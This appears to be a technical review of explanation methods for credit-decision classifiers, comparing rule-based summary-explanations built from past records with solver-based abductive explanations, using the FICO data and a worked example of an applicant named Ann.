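These tight thresholds make the rule as short as possible but give it low support, since people who are even slightly safer than the applicant fall outside it. The ContMaxSupport algorithm loosens the thresholds. It takes several of the shortest rules and moves each threshold outwards, one recorded value at a time, as long as the rule covers no case with the opposite prediction. It then returns the rule that has gained the most support. Because it starts only from the shortest rules, it can miss a longer rule that covers more people.

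### Sizes, supports and running times

In the challenge entry, Chen and colleagues generated a rule for each of the roughly 10,000 people in the FICO data and checked it against everyone else's records.

| Rule chosen | Average number of conditions | Rules with support below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest, whatever its support | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Most support at the smallest size | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| Most support with up to one more condition | 3.6 | 1.2% |
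| Most support with up to two more conditions | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Choosing the best-supported rule of the same length halves the number of poorly supported rules without giving the reader more to read. Allowing one more condition also looks worthwhile. The case for allowing two is weaker, because it helps only about one person in a hundred by this measure and raises the average above the four reasons that the CFPB considers useful.

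The 2019 preprint by Rudin and Shaposhnik reports a much larger experiment on the same data, with 9,871 people. The researchers trained eight kinds of model, including random forests, logistic regression and support vector machines, on three quarters of the records. The models were about equally accurate but often disagreed about individuals, which made them a useful test of a method meant to work for any model. The researchers generated almost 395,000 rules, about forty per person, over two weeks on three machines.

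With features cut into ranges by hand, the rules had just under three conditions on average, and 90% had four or fewer. Their average support was 778, but one rule in ten had a support of 17 or less, so a few very broad rules account for much of that average. Allowing about one more condition raised the average support by roughly 300. ContMaxSupport, which chooses its own thresholds, produced shorter rules with higher support, averaging 2.14 conditions and a support of 1,020. Rudin and Shaposhnik conclude that it is best not to cut features into ranges beforehand. However, choosing thresholds freely also makes it easier to fit a rule to chance patterns in the records, and neither the number of conditions nor the support measures that directly.

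The challenge team found a shortest rule in less than 7 seconds per person, and the preprint reports less than 15 seconds in most cases. ContMaxSupport took less than 30 seconds. In the 2023 journal version, Rudin and Shaposhnik describe the whole approach as taking "seconds", while the preprint's summary says only that it takes a short time.

Maximizing support exactly can be slow. In the preprint, BinMaxSupport was stopped after a minute and the best rule found by then was kept, so some of the rules may have less support than is possible. Peng and colleagues ran the same program until it finished, using a different solver and a limit of four conditions. It took an average of 101 seconds for 1,000 records and 1,852 seconds (about half an hour) for 10,000. They report that on large datasets, consistent rules tend to be long or poorly supported, or don't exist within the limit. A lender with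 millions of records would probably have to accept approximate answers or allow a few exceptions to the rules.

### Showing the applicant similar cases

A lender can also use a rule to find past cases to show the applicant. Chen and colleagues take everyone who satisfies the rule and rank them by how many features fall in the same range as the applicant's. For example, a risk estimate of 73 counts as similar to one of 75 because the model treats them alike. The applicant then sees the five closest cases.

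In the published example, the model predicted default for the applicant and, as the rule guarantees, for all five similar people. Four of the five defaulted. The fifth, who had the same risk estimate as the applicant and somewhat older accounts, paid on time. The rule is still correct because it describes what the model predicted, not what people did. But an applicant who hears that 700 people were "predicted to default" could easily think that 700 people defaulted.

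### A true rule about a feature the model ignores

The main objection to these rules is that one can hold for every past applicant even if the model never uses the feature it mentions. Suppose Ann's lender also records whether each applicant rents, but gives no points for it. By coincidence, the four people it refused all rented, as Ann does, and the five it approved all owned their homes. The rule "the lender refused all past applicants who rent" then applies to Ann and has only one condition. Its support is four, compared with three for the missed-payment rule, so BinMaxSupport would choose it. Ann would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the lender penalizes renters.

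The method can't detect the mistake because it uses only the records and the predictions. If two models made the same predictions for everyone in the records, Ann would get the same rule from both, even if only one of them uses rent. The two measures of faithfulness proposed by Dasgupta and colleagues wouldn't detect the mistake either, because they test whether an explanation matches the model's behavior, not whether it names the features behind that behavior. The rule about renters gets a perfect score on both measures on the records, since everyone who fits it got the same prediction.

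Rudin and Shaposhnik raise the problem themselves. Their example is a rule that everyone with less than five years of credit history was predicted to default, which they say would hold whether or not the model used that feature. They see the same confusion in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict reoffending. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a rule that mentions race can match the tool's predictions even though race isn't an input. They accuse the news organization ProPublica of treating such a match as evidence about how the tool works. (ProPublica also compared how often the tool was wrong about Black and white defendants, and that comparison doesn't depend on whether race is an input.)

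They answer that they call the rules summaries, which aren't meant to describe how the model reached its predictions. The name is accurate, and more careful than most of the field, but it limits what a lender can do with the rules. A refusal notice in the United States may list only factors that the lender used, and a true summary might not contain any of them. A lender could avoid the worst errors by giving the algorithm only features that the model takes as inputs. That would remove the rule about renters, but it wouldn't help if the model took rent as an input and gave it almost no weight.

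### Putting the rules on top of a readable model

The Duke team's other answer was to build a model that people can read in full, so that the summaries are an optional extra. Their two-layer additive risk model works like a traditional scorecard with an additional step. It starts by turning each feature into points. The external risk estimate, for example, works as follows:

| External risk estimate | Points towards default |
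|---|---|
| 63 or less | +1.799 |
| 64–70 | +1.017 |
| 71–75 | +0.269 |
| 76–80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

To meet FICO's requirement that risk move in one direction, the training procedure prevents the points from rising as the estimate improves. The 23 features belong to ten groups of one to four related features, such as those about late payments. Within each group, the model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability of default, so each group is itself a small risk model. The model then takes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities and converts it into the final probability.

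The model also produces its own list of reasons, without searching for rules, by picking the two groups that add most to the person's risk and then the two largest contributions within each. For one sample applicant with a 95.2% risk of default, two of the four reasons were an average account age of 48 months or less and an average account age of 69 months or less. The second follows from the first, so the applicant gets only three distinct reasons.

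Chen and colleagues compared the model with more than a dozen alternatives. They trained each on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, and did this ten times. About half the people in the data defaulted, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Accuracy on people not used in training |
|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |
| The same approach with one layer | 73.6% |
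| XGBoost (many small decision trees combined) | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 69.7% |

All of these models used features already divided into ranges, and every type did worse with the raw numbers. The differences between the most accurate models are too small to show that the readable model is better, since its accuracy typically varied by two percentage points from one test to the next. But the team only needed to show that it is no worse, which seems true for these data. Most other contestants built models that nobody could read and then tried to explain them. On this evidence, using unreadable models did not improve their accuracy.

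The result may not carry over to every lender. FICO's 23 features were already meaningful summaries of a person's credit history, and according to the 2018 entry, most methods perform about equally well on data like that. A lender with a thousand raw inputs could lose more accuracy by insisting on a readable model.

With a readable model, anyone can check whether a summary names a feature that matters. The 700-person rule passes this check in part, because a risk estimate of 63 or less earns the most points that feature can give. Ann could see that her missed payment counts for 3 points and renting for none. But the check requires the lender to publish the model, and Chen and colleagues doubted that companies had much reason to do so. If a lender publishes only the rule, the applicant can't tell whether it names a feature that matters, like missed payments, or one that doesn't, like renting.

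## Rules that allow exceptions, and whether rules hold for new cases

One new record can break a rule that has no exceptions. If Ann's lender finds a record of a past applicant, 1000, who got the loan with a missed payment and no other problem, Ann's shortest perfect rule must add a short history as a condition. The rule then covers only Ann and applicant 1110.

The lender could instead keep the missed payment as the only condition and admit the exception. Five people in the records, counting Ann, have a missed payment, and the lender refused four of them. This makes the rule 0.8-consistent. A rule is q-consistent if at least a fraction q of the recorded cases that meet its conditions had the stated outcome. Peng and colleagues proposed such rules because rules without exceptions often cover too few people to be convincing.

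| Rule for Ann | Conditions | People covered | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 11 | 45% |
| Missed payment | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| Missed payment and short history | 2 | 2 | 100% |

There is a trade-off between size, support and consistency here, and no row is best on all three. "Four out of five" is true, but Ann will want to know why her result differed from the fifth person's. Only the longer rule points to a possible reason, which is that the fifth person had a long credit history.

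### Searching for rules with exceptions

The integer program for perfect rules excludes every case with the opposite outcome. Peng and colleagues let the program cover such a case as long as it counts the case as an exception. Every recorded case i now has a variable rᵢ, equal to 1 if the rule covers it, and the program maximizes the sum of them all. As before, bₚ is 1 if the rule includes condition p, and zᵢₚ is 1 if case i fails that condition. Two constraints do most of the new work:

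- zᵢ₁b₁ + … + zᵢₙbₙ + rᵢ ≥ 1 for every case i with the opposite outcome
- (a₁ − q)r₁ + (a₂ − q)r₂ + … ≥ 0, summed over all cases, where aᵢ is 1 if case i has the applicant's outcome and 0 if not

Under the first constraint, a case with the opposite outcome must either fail one of the rule's conditions or count as covered. Without this constraint, the program could leave exceptions out of the count. The second constraint keeps the share of exceptions within the limit. When q is 0.8, each refused person whom Ann's rule covers adds 0.2 and each approved person subtracts 0.8. Four refusals and one approval give zero, so the missed-payment rule just passes. When q is 0.85, the total is −0.25, and Ann needs the longer rule again.

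Allowing exceptions makes the search problem larger and harder to prune. On the FICO data, where about half the people defaulted, it adds roughly 5,000 variables and 5,000 constraints. A search for a perfect rule can discard any combination of conditions that even one person with the opposite outcome meets, but once exceptions are allowed, whether a combination can be discarded depends on the total number of such people.

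Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues also allow exceptions, but they limit the share of all opposite-prediction cases that a rule may cover. With a limit of 4%, their rules were shorter on average than the shortest perfect rules in 28 of 34 datasets. But this limit protects the reader less than q does. If 5,000 people have the opposite prediction, a rule may cover 200 of them. If it also covered only 100 people with the applicant's own prediction, it would still pass, although it would be wrong about two thirds of the people it covers.

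### A faster search on small samples

To save time, Peng and colleagues break the problem into 40 smaller ones. For each, their method draws 100 records at random and a quarter of the conditions the applicant meets, then finds the perfect rule with the most support. It checks the 40 rules against all the records and keeps one that combines large support with adequate consistency. A rule that is perfect on 100 records will usually have exceptions among 10,000, so the method produces rules with exceptions even though it searches each sample for perfect ones.

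The draw favors conditions with higher scores. A condition's score is the number of people with the applicant's outcome who meet it, minus the number with the opposite outcome who meet it. In Ann's case, a missed payment scores 4 − 1 = 3, a short history and few inquiries score 1 each, and the absence of a high balance scores 1 − 5 = −4. The method would therefore pick the missed payment most often.

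Peng and colleagues ran each search 40 times on the FICO data, with at most four conditions per rule and a target consistency of 0.85.

| Search | Records | Time (seconds) | People covered | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest perfect rule | 1,000 | 0.06 | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| Perfect rule with most support | 1,000 | 101 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Rule with exceptions, exact search | 1,000 | 2,375 | 156 | 0.85 |
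| Rule with exceptions, fast search | 1,000 | 3.8 | 128 | 0.84 |
| Shortest perfect rule | 10,000 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.00 |
| Perfect rule with most support | 10,000 | 1,852 | 22 | 1.00 |
| Rule with exceptions, exact search | 10,000 | over 7,200 | none found in time | – |
| Rule with exceptions, fast search | 10,000 | 3.7 | 962 | 0.77 |

At 1,000 records, the fast search achieves most of the exact search's support in under four seconds instead of forty minutes. At 10,000, it is the only practical way to allow exceptions, but its average consistency is 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the people covered are exceptions when the user asked for at most 15%. Part of its support of 962 comes from this lower consistency. *An Improved Summary–Explanation Method for Promoting Trust Through Greater Support* (2025), the journal version of the work, describes a final step that helps explain the gap. The method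 first looks for rules with a consistency above 80%, then lowers the threshold to 75%, and so on. Larger samples of up to 500 records generally raised the consistency but took more time.

Whether 0.77 is good depends on how common the outcome is. On the FICO data, a rule with no conditions would be about 0.5-consistent, so 0.77 is a real improvement. The journal version also reports results for 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 78% of whom had not defaulted. There, rules from the fast search averaged 0.70 consistency, while a rule with no conditions would average about 0.65 over the same mix of customers, so an applicant who read "70% of similar people" would learn very little.

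### Why the perfect rules cover so few people

Perfect rules covered 778 people on average in Rudin and Shaposhnik's 2019 experiments, but only about 22 in Peng and colleagues' experiments on nearly the same records. The main reason is probably that Rudin and Shaposhnik's rules describe a model's predictions, while Peng and colleagues' rules describe what borrowers did. According to the journal version of Peng and colleagues' paper, the label is the recorded repayment status and the method uses no prediction model.

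Most models make the same prediction for two people with almost identical credit files, but one may repay and the other default. The best models for these data are right about 74% of the time, so they mispredict roughly one person in four. A rule about repayment that allows no exceptions must exclude everyone whose outcome contradicts it, so it can cover only small groups of borrowers.

The two averages also aren't comparable. Peng and colleagues use a geometric mean, adding one to each value first and subtracting one at the end, which reduces the influence of very large values. For two rules that cover 10 and 1,000 people, the ordinary average is 505 and theirs is 104. Since a few very broad rules account for much of the 778, the different averaging method could explain a good part of the difference.

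Despite their labels, both versions of the paper give example rules about people who were "predicted to default". The figures in these examples are also unreliable. Peng and colleagues report a support of 594 for two conditions in one sentence and 2,000 for the same two conditions in another, although support doesn't depend on the outcome or on q.

For a refused applicant, the choice of label matters more than the averages. A rule about predictions describes how the lender treats people like her, while a rule about repayment offers a possible justification for that treatment. But she has no repayment record on the new loan, so the lender would have to use its own prediction in place of the missing outcome before it could search for a rule about repayment.

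### Trying the rules on more records

Peng and colleagues also searched part of the FICO data and then checked the resulting rules on all of it. Perfect rules found in 1,000 records were only 0.79-consistent on the full set of about 10,000. Rules with exceptions, found by exact search, fell from 0.85 to 0.78. The two kinds of rule were therefore almost equally reliable on the full data, but the rules with exceptions covered 1,543 people there, while the perfect rules covered 322. This is the best argument for allowing exceptions, at least in rules about repayment.

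The full set includes the records used in the search, which makes the perfect rules look better than they are. Subtracting those records gives a rough idea of how well the rules worked on new people.

| Records searched | People covered there | People covered in the full data | Consistency in the full data | Approximate consistency on the remaining people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 322 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
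| 4,000 | 26 | 68 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 7,000 | 22 | 33 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The last column combines averages from separate runs, so its trend matters more than its exact values. As the search covers more records, a growing share of the people in the test are the ones the search started with, which makes perfect rules look more reliable than they are. On new people, the rules from 7,000 records did little better than chance. With more records, fewer rules hold without exception, and luck increasingly explains the ones that do.

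Luck can easily produce such rules. If 77% of the people who fit a rule default, the chance that 30 of them chosen at random all default is about 1 in 2,500. That would be strong evidence against coincidence if the lender had tested only this rule, but a search over combinations of four conditions can consider hundreds of thousands of rules.

### What a perfect record says about the next applicant

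A rule can be certain only if the records already contain every combination of feature values it covers, however thorough the search that found it. *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) proves this for features with a fixed list of possible values. If a combination is missing, the model might give it the opposite prediction, and nothing in the records excludes this. For Ann, the shortest rule with this certainty has three conditions: a missed payment, a short history and few inquiries. Only two combinations fit it, and both are in the records.

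Rules this certain are usually very long. On a dataset of 59 animals with 16 features, the shortest rule that Mencía and colleagues found for any animal used 14 features. On 3,196 chess positions with 36 features, the shortest rule used 31. The rules were short, averaging about two features, only when the data contained every possible combination of feature values, as in a set of 1,728 car descriptions.

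A lender can settle for a statement that is probably true. Suppose that a share ε of all future applicants who fit a rule would be exceptions. The chance that s people in the records fit the rule without a single exception is (1 − ε)ˢ, which is at most e^(−εs). If the lender picked the rule from M candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad has a perfect record is at most M times as large. Setting M × e^(−εs) equal to 5% and solving for ε gives a limit on the exception rate that holds with 95% confidence:

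ε ≤ (ln M + ln 20)/s, or about (ln M + 3)/s

Statisticians call this calculation a union bound because it adds up the chances of failure for all the candidates. With 50 possible conditions and rules that use up to three of them, there are M = 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,875 candidates, so ln M is about 9.9.

| People covered, with no exceptions | Highest exception rate if the lender tested one rule | Highest exception rate if it picked from 20,875 |
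|---|---|---|
| 594 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 30 | 10% | 43% |
| 17 | 18% | 76% |

A rule that covers 594 people is therefore good evidence about the next applicant, even after a large search, but a rule that covers only 17 is not. A tenth of Rudin and Shaposhnik's rules from features cut into ranges by hand covered 17 people or fewer. The 76% is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower, but the records alone aren't enough to show that.

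The calculation requires the records to be independent draws from the same population as future applicants, which fails if the economy changes or the lender attracts different customers. The model must also stay the same, and the lender must not have trained it on the records used to count support. The lender must also fix the list of candidates before looking at the records. Chen and colleagues instead chose their thresholds by checking which ones best separated the people who defaulted from those who didn't.

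Counting every threshold the search could have chosen fixes this last problem. With 23 features and 100 possible thresholds for each, there are about two billion rules of up to three conditions. The limit for a rule about 594 people rises only from 2% to 4%, because the formula uses the logarithm of M. For a rule about 17 people, the limit exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

Another solution is to find the rule in one half of the records and count its supporters in the other. The second half then tests only one rule, so 17 new supporters without an exception would bring the limit down to 18%. But this leaves fewer records for the search, and some rules that had no exceptions in the first half will have them in the second.

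The same reasoning works for rules with exceptions. With 95% confidence, a rule's consistency on new cases is at most √((ln M + 3)/(2s)) below its consistency in the records, where M is the number of candidate rules and s is the rule's support. For 20,875 candidates, this margin is about 8 percentage points at a support of 962 and 20 points at 156. Broad rules are somewhat less consistent in the records, but their consistency there is a more reliable guide to new cases.

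Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, built a method on a similar bound. For d yes-or-no features and rules of at most k conditions, they count at most dᵏ candidate rules. Their method needs (2/ε²) × (k ln d + ln(2/δ)) labeled cases, where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of failure. For 50 features, at most three conditions, a 10% error and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 3,100 cases.

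Their guarantee is weaker than it may look to an applicant. It limits the extra error over the whole population when each rule is used as a complete classifier that predicts the opposite label for everyone the rule doesn't cover. A rule that covers 1% of people could be wrong about half of them and add only half a percentage point to that error. Koriche and colleagues point out that the bound holds only on average over the cases explained, so it guarantees nothing about any particular person's rule.

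### Testing a whole explanation method

A lender that sends thousands of explanations needs to know how reliable they are overall. Dasgupta and colleagues estimate this from a sample of cases. For each case, they find the other sampled cases that fit its rule and calculate the share with the same prediction. They then average these shares. The result estimates their measure of sufficiency, which for rules is the same idea as q-consistency. (Their own "consistency" compares only cases that received the same explanation.)

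Leaving out the case being explained makes the score stricter. Ann's missed-payment rule then scores three out of four, or 0.75, because her own refusal no longer counts in its favor. The sample should also be new, because a perfect rule scores 1 by construction on the records it came from. *DISCRET* (2024), a method for explaining estimates of treatment effects, doesn't appear to avoid the need for new cases. It reports this measure, sufficiency, only for methods that produce rules, since the test has to establish which other cases an explanation fits.

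The test needs more cases when each rule fits fewer people. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that for a sample of n cases, the average squared error is at most 4/n plus the square of a second term. This term accounts for the estimate scoring an explanation as zero when it fits nobody else in the sample. If every rule fits 1% of people, the term is about 0.37 for a sample of 100 but almost zero for 1,000. If every rule fits only 0.17% of people, the term is still about 0.18 for a sample of 1,000.

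Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated the problem with decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true score was 1. For a tree with 64 possible explanations, a small sample gave an accurate estimate. For a tree with 2,048, the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach even 0.9. If every case gets a unique explanation, no sample is large enough. They constructed two methods that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has a true score of 1 and the other 0.5. Short rules that apply to many people are easier to read and check.

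Some of their experiments tested rules about a model's predictions on people the model had not seen in training. For one person in a set of census data, they compared two rules about a prediction of low income. The looser rule covered 7,438 people in the test data, 95% of whom had the same prediction. The stricter one covered 1,690, 98% of whom had the same prediction. Both held up far better than Peng and colleagues' rules about repayment. One example can't show how much of the difference comes from using predictions, but predictions should be easier to summarize because, unlike repayment, they don't depend on luck. The 2026 comparison by Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues covers 35 datasets but doesn't settle the matter, because they scored each rule on the same records they used to find it.

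An explanation method's score also depends on the population it is tested on. Dasgupta and colleagues randomly split the census data into two groups, with about three quarters of the higher earners in one and about three quarters of the lower earners in the other. They then compared four explanation methods on their measure of consistency. A rule-based method scored highest in one group, with 0.93, and SHAP scored highest in the other, with 0.89. A lender that moves into a new market would therefore have to test its explanations again, even if it kept the same model.

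## Reasons proved sufficient for every possible input

A lender with access to its own model can calculate the model's decision for applicants who aren't in the records. Ann's lender would approve someone with a missed payment and no other problem, so the missed payment alone was not enough to refuse her. Adding her short history was enough, because the two together are worth 5 points and no answer to the other two questions can lower the total.

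These two facts are Ann's abductive explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) defined such explanations for classifiers based on probabilities. In its example, a university decides on applicants from four yes-or-no facts. It rejects one student for failing the entrance exam and having low grades, and would have done so regardless of the student's work experience or whether this was a first application. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) extended the idea to any model that can be written as a list of mathematical constraints.

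An abductive explanation for Ann's denial must exclude every combination of answers her lender would approve, whereas a summary-explanation only has to exclude the approved ones in the records. The lender would approve seven of the sixteen possible combinations. Five are in the records, and a missed payment excludes all five. The other two are 0010 and 1000. A missed payment doesn't exclude 1000, so the abductive explanation must include the short history too.

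An abductive explanation can't hold by luck, as a rule about 17 past applicants might. It also can't name a feature that the model ignores. The rule about renters doesn't qualify, for example, because renting doesn't change the score. This suits American refusal notices, which are allowed to list only factors the lender used. But to find an abductive explanation, the lender needs the model itself, in a form that a computer can reason about, not just a list of its predictions.

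### Freeing one feature at a time

The simplest method starts with all of the applicant's values fixed and tries to free them one by one. If the prediction could then change, the feature goes back into the explanation. If it couldn't, the feature stays free. For Ann, the steps are:

| Feature freed | Lowest possible score | Could the lender approve? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 2 | Yes | Keep it |
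| Short history | 3 | Yes | Keep it |
| High balance | 5 | No | Drop it |
| Many inquiries | 5 | No | Drop it |

Four yes-or-no questions have few enough combinations of answers to check by hand, but thirty have more than a billion. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore use a solver, a program that either finds values meeting a list of constraints or proves that none exist. For a neural network, the constraints describe each artificial neuron, with a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active. They also require the fixed features to keep their values and the network to return a different label. If the solver proves that no input meets all the constraints, the feature being tested can be left out of the reason. The method needs only one such check per feature.

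The result never contains a redundant feature. The method kept each feature because freeing it could change the prediction, even with the other remaining features fixed. Later steps can only free more features, so freeing any feature in the result could still change the prediction.

However, a different, smaller set might also have worked. Past applicant 0000 had none of the four problems and got the loan with 0 points. If the method frees the missed-payment question first, the score can reach only 3, so that question drops out. The method must then keep the other three, because freeing any of them as well would allow a score of at least 4. If it instead frees inquiries first and then balance, it ends with only two features: no missed payment and no short history. Both sets are valid abductive explanations of the approval.

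### Finding the smallest explanation

To guarantee the smallest explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues work in the other direction, starting with nothing fixed and learning from counterexamples. For applicant 0000, the search could go like this:

1. With nothing fixed, the solver finds a refused applicant, 1001. This applicant differs from 0000 on missed payments and inquiries, so any explanation must fix at least one of those two.
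2. The method tries the missed-payment question alone. The solver finds another refused applicant, 0110, so the explanation must also fix history or balance.
3. The method tries missed payments and history. The score can now reach only 3, and the solver proves that no refused applicant fits.

A hitting set contains at least one member of every group on a list. At each step, the method tries the smallest hitting set for the groups found so far. No single feature meets both requirements above, so every explanation of this approval has at least two features. Finding this set is the same kind of covering problem as with past records, except that the solver produces the cases to exclude as they become relevant. In the worst case, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of features.

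### A shortcut for models that add up points

Ann's lender doesn't need to do any of this searching. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) showed that sorting the features is enough for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and compares the total with a threshold.

The calculation starts from the worst case for the prediction. If all of Ann's answers were free to vary, her score could be as low as 0. Fixing her missed payment raises this minimum by 3, and fixing her short history raises it by 2. Fixing her other two answers adds nothing, because both earn 0 points. The method takes the largest gains first and stops when the minimum reaches 4, which happens after two features.

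This always gives a smallest explanation. The k largest gains add up to at least as much as any other k gains, so if those k features are not enough, no other k features will be. Each numeric feature needs a lower and an upper limit, because the worst case lies at one end of its range. The reason can then be a condition, such as "income of $30,000 or less".

The shortcut also covers naive Bayes classifiers, because they multiply probabilities, which is equivalent to adding the logarithms. Shih and colleagues' method first converts such a classifier into a diagram of all its decisions. When Marques-Silva and colleagues tried this on 37 classifiers, the conversion ran out of time or memory on 28 of them. Their own method took at most a few tens of microseconds per explanation.

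### Trees, forests and neural networks

Other models have no such shortcut. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard two tasks are for three kinds of model.

| Model | Checking that a reason is sufficient | Finding the smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | NP-complete |
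| Neural network | coNP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |

Finding the shortest explanation is hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to read. Each path to the opposite decision contains at least one test that the applicant doesn't meet, and the explanation must include enough features to rule out every such path. Choosing the fewest is again the set cover problem. Finding an explanation without redundant features is still fast, because each step only checks whether the remaining features rule out all those paths when one feature is removed.

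With a neural network, a single check can be as hard as proving that a logical puzzle has no solution. To find the smallest reason, the computer must search through candidate sets of features and run such a check on each. Koriche and Bounia report that finding the smallest reason is just as hard for random forests, and that looking only for very short reasons doesn't remove the difficulty. Trying every set of k features out of d takes roughly dᵏ checks, and complexity theorists don't expect a method for neural networks whose exponent doesn't grow with k.

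These results describe the worst case. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) applied a logic solver to forests trained on 32 datasets. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) note that the tree-based models in this field are often small enough for such solvers. The solvers are much less likely to work for a lender that uses a large neural network.

### How long the explanations are

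Ignatiev and colleagues trained small neural networks, with 10 to 20 neurons in one hidden layer, on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features. Freeing one feature at a time left explanations that contained 60.5% of the features on average. They consider this a reasonable reduction, but the average explanation was within Sun and colleagues' limit for sparsity, seven features, on only three datasets. On nine datasets, at least one prediction had no sufficient reason shorter than the full set of features.

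Searching for the smallest explanation helped only a little. On the nine datasets where the search finished within the half-hour limit, it reduced the average explanation from about 58% of the features to about 53%. For images of handwritten digits, the simpler method's explanations contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500, and the search for the smallest explanation found none within an hour.

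The length of an explanation depends on the model as well as the case. Shih and colleagues explained why a naive Bayes classifier identified a member of Congress as a Republican from 16 votes, and the shortest explanation used nine of them. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and got explanations of three to five votes for the same politician. They suggest the difference may arise because neural networks generalize better. A simpler possibility is that these networks relied on fewer votes, while naive Bayes spread its weight over many.

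Linear models allow exact answers for larger problems, and *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) computes them for ten datasets. When a score falls between two thresholds, its models leave the decision to a person, who may want to know why the model did not decide.

| Dataset | Features | Average size, decided cases | Average size, undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
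| Diabetes (Pima) | 8 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Credit cards | 29 | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Spam | 57 | 28.2 | 44.0 |
| Digits (3 or 8) | 784 | 253 | 533 |

Most of these explanations are too long to read, although in the decided cases no shorter explanation has the same guarantee. The exception is the breast cancer model, whose explanations use about two of the 30 features.

Undecided cases usually need longer explanations because the fixed features must keep the score from going too high or too low. Suppose Ann's lender sent everyone with 3 or 4 points to a loan officer. Applicant 0101 has 3 points, and changing any one answer would move the score out of that range, so the explanation needs all four features. Under the actual rule, having no missed payment and no high balance is enough to explain this applicant's approval.

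Sorting no longer works with two limits, so Fernandes and Rocha use an integer program, which took less than a fifth of a second on average, even for the digits. For undecided cases in a heart disease dataset, their explanations averaged 6.84 features, while an older method that, unlike theirs, doesn't guarantee the smallest size averaged 6.61. This is impossible if both methods explained the same cases correctly.

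Explanations can be much shorter if they use larger units than pixels. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, such as "harbour" and "forest". They looked for minimal sets of concepts that preserved a network's prediction when all the others were erased from its internal representation of the image. For some images of ships, "harbour" was enough. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones. However, one of the three search methods was limited to sets of up to two concepts, which may have favored short explanations.

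The guarantee is also weaker because it covers versions of one image with concepts erased, not every possible image. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never turns the network away from its original prediction, so that they can run one test instead of trying every combination. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls explanation size one of the most visible limitations of formal methods. One response is to accept reasons that are sufficient with high probability rather than with certainty.

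### Applicants who can't exist

These explanations are long partly because they must hold even for inputs that will never occur. A solver may generate an applicant with five late accounts but only three accounts in total, or an image of random static, and the explanation must exclude that input if the model gives it the opposite label. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, which probably helps explain why a guarantee for digits requires hundreds of pixels.

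A lender can avoid this by giving the solver constraints on the inputs, an approach described in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022). Suppose the credit bureau deletes missed payments from the file of anyone with a long history and a low balance. Then nobody can be a 1000 or a 1001. Every remaining applicant with a missed payment has at least 5 points, so Ann's explanation shrinks to the missed payment alone. Adding a constraint never makes the shortest explanation longer, because it only removes cases the explanation has to exclude.

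The guarantee then depends on the constraints being true. Late accounts can never outnumber total accounts, but a constraint based on the bureau's policy on missed payments could stop holding if the bureau changed that policy. Inferring constraints from past data is riskier still, because a combination may be missing only because it is rare. A lender that ruled out every combination absent from its records would again have only Ann's summary-explanation, with no guarantee for new applicants.

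### Thousands of explanations for one decision

Ann's refusal has only one abductive explanation, which is unusual. Ben has a missed payment, a short history and many inquiries. His refusal has two abductive explanations of the same size, one combining the missed payment with the short history and the other combining it with the inquiries. Both are true and neither has a redundant feature, so the lender can choose the one it would rather discuss.

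Larger models allow far more explanations for a single decision. If a model gives one point for each of 20 problems and refuses anyone with 10 or more, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 explanations, each with exactly ten features. Shih and colleagues found 30 explanations for their politician, two of which tied for the shortest. Marques-Silva and colleagues counted explanations for 94,174 cases and found an average of 29,207 per case, even though they stopped counting at a million.

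With simpler methods, the choice of explanation may depend on an arbitrary detail of the program, such as the order in which it frees the features. When Ignatiev and colleagues freed the pixels in an image of a digit from top left to bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. When they started far from the center, they got a different explanation of the same prediction. A lender could shape its explanations by choosing the order.

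One remedy is to report several explanations. This is easy for Ben, because the missed payment was enough together with either of the other two problems. Marques-Silva and colleagues can list a million explanations for a linear model in at most 12 seconds, but no applicant could read that many. A few may be enough to describe a group of similar decisions. Canizales and colleagues found hundreds or thousands of explanations in total, but in most of the groups they studied, such as correctly classified pictures of cats, ten or fewer covered all the images.

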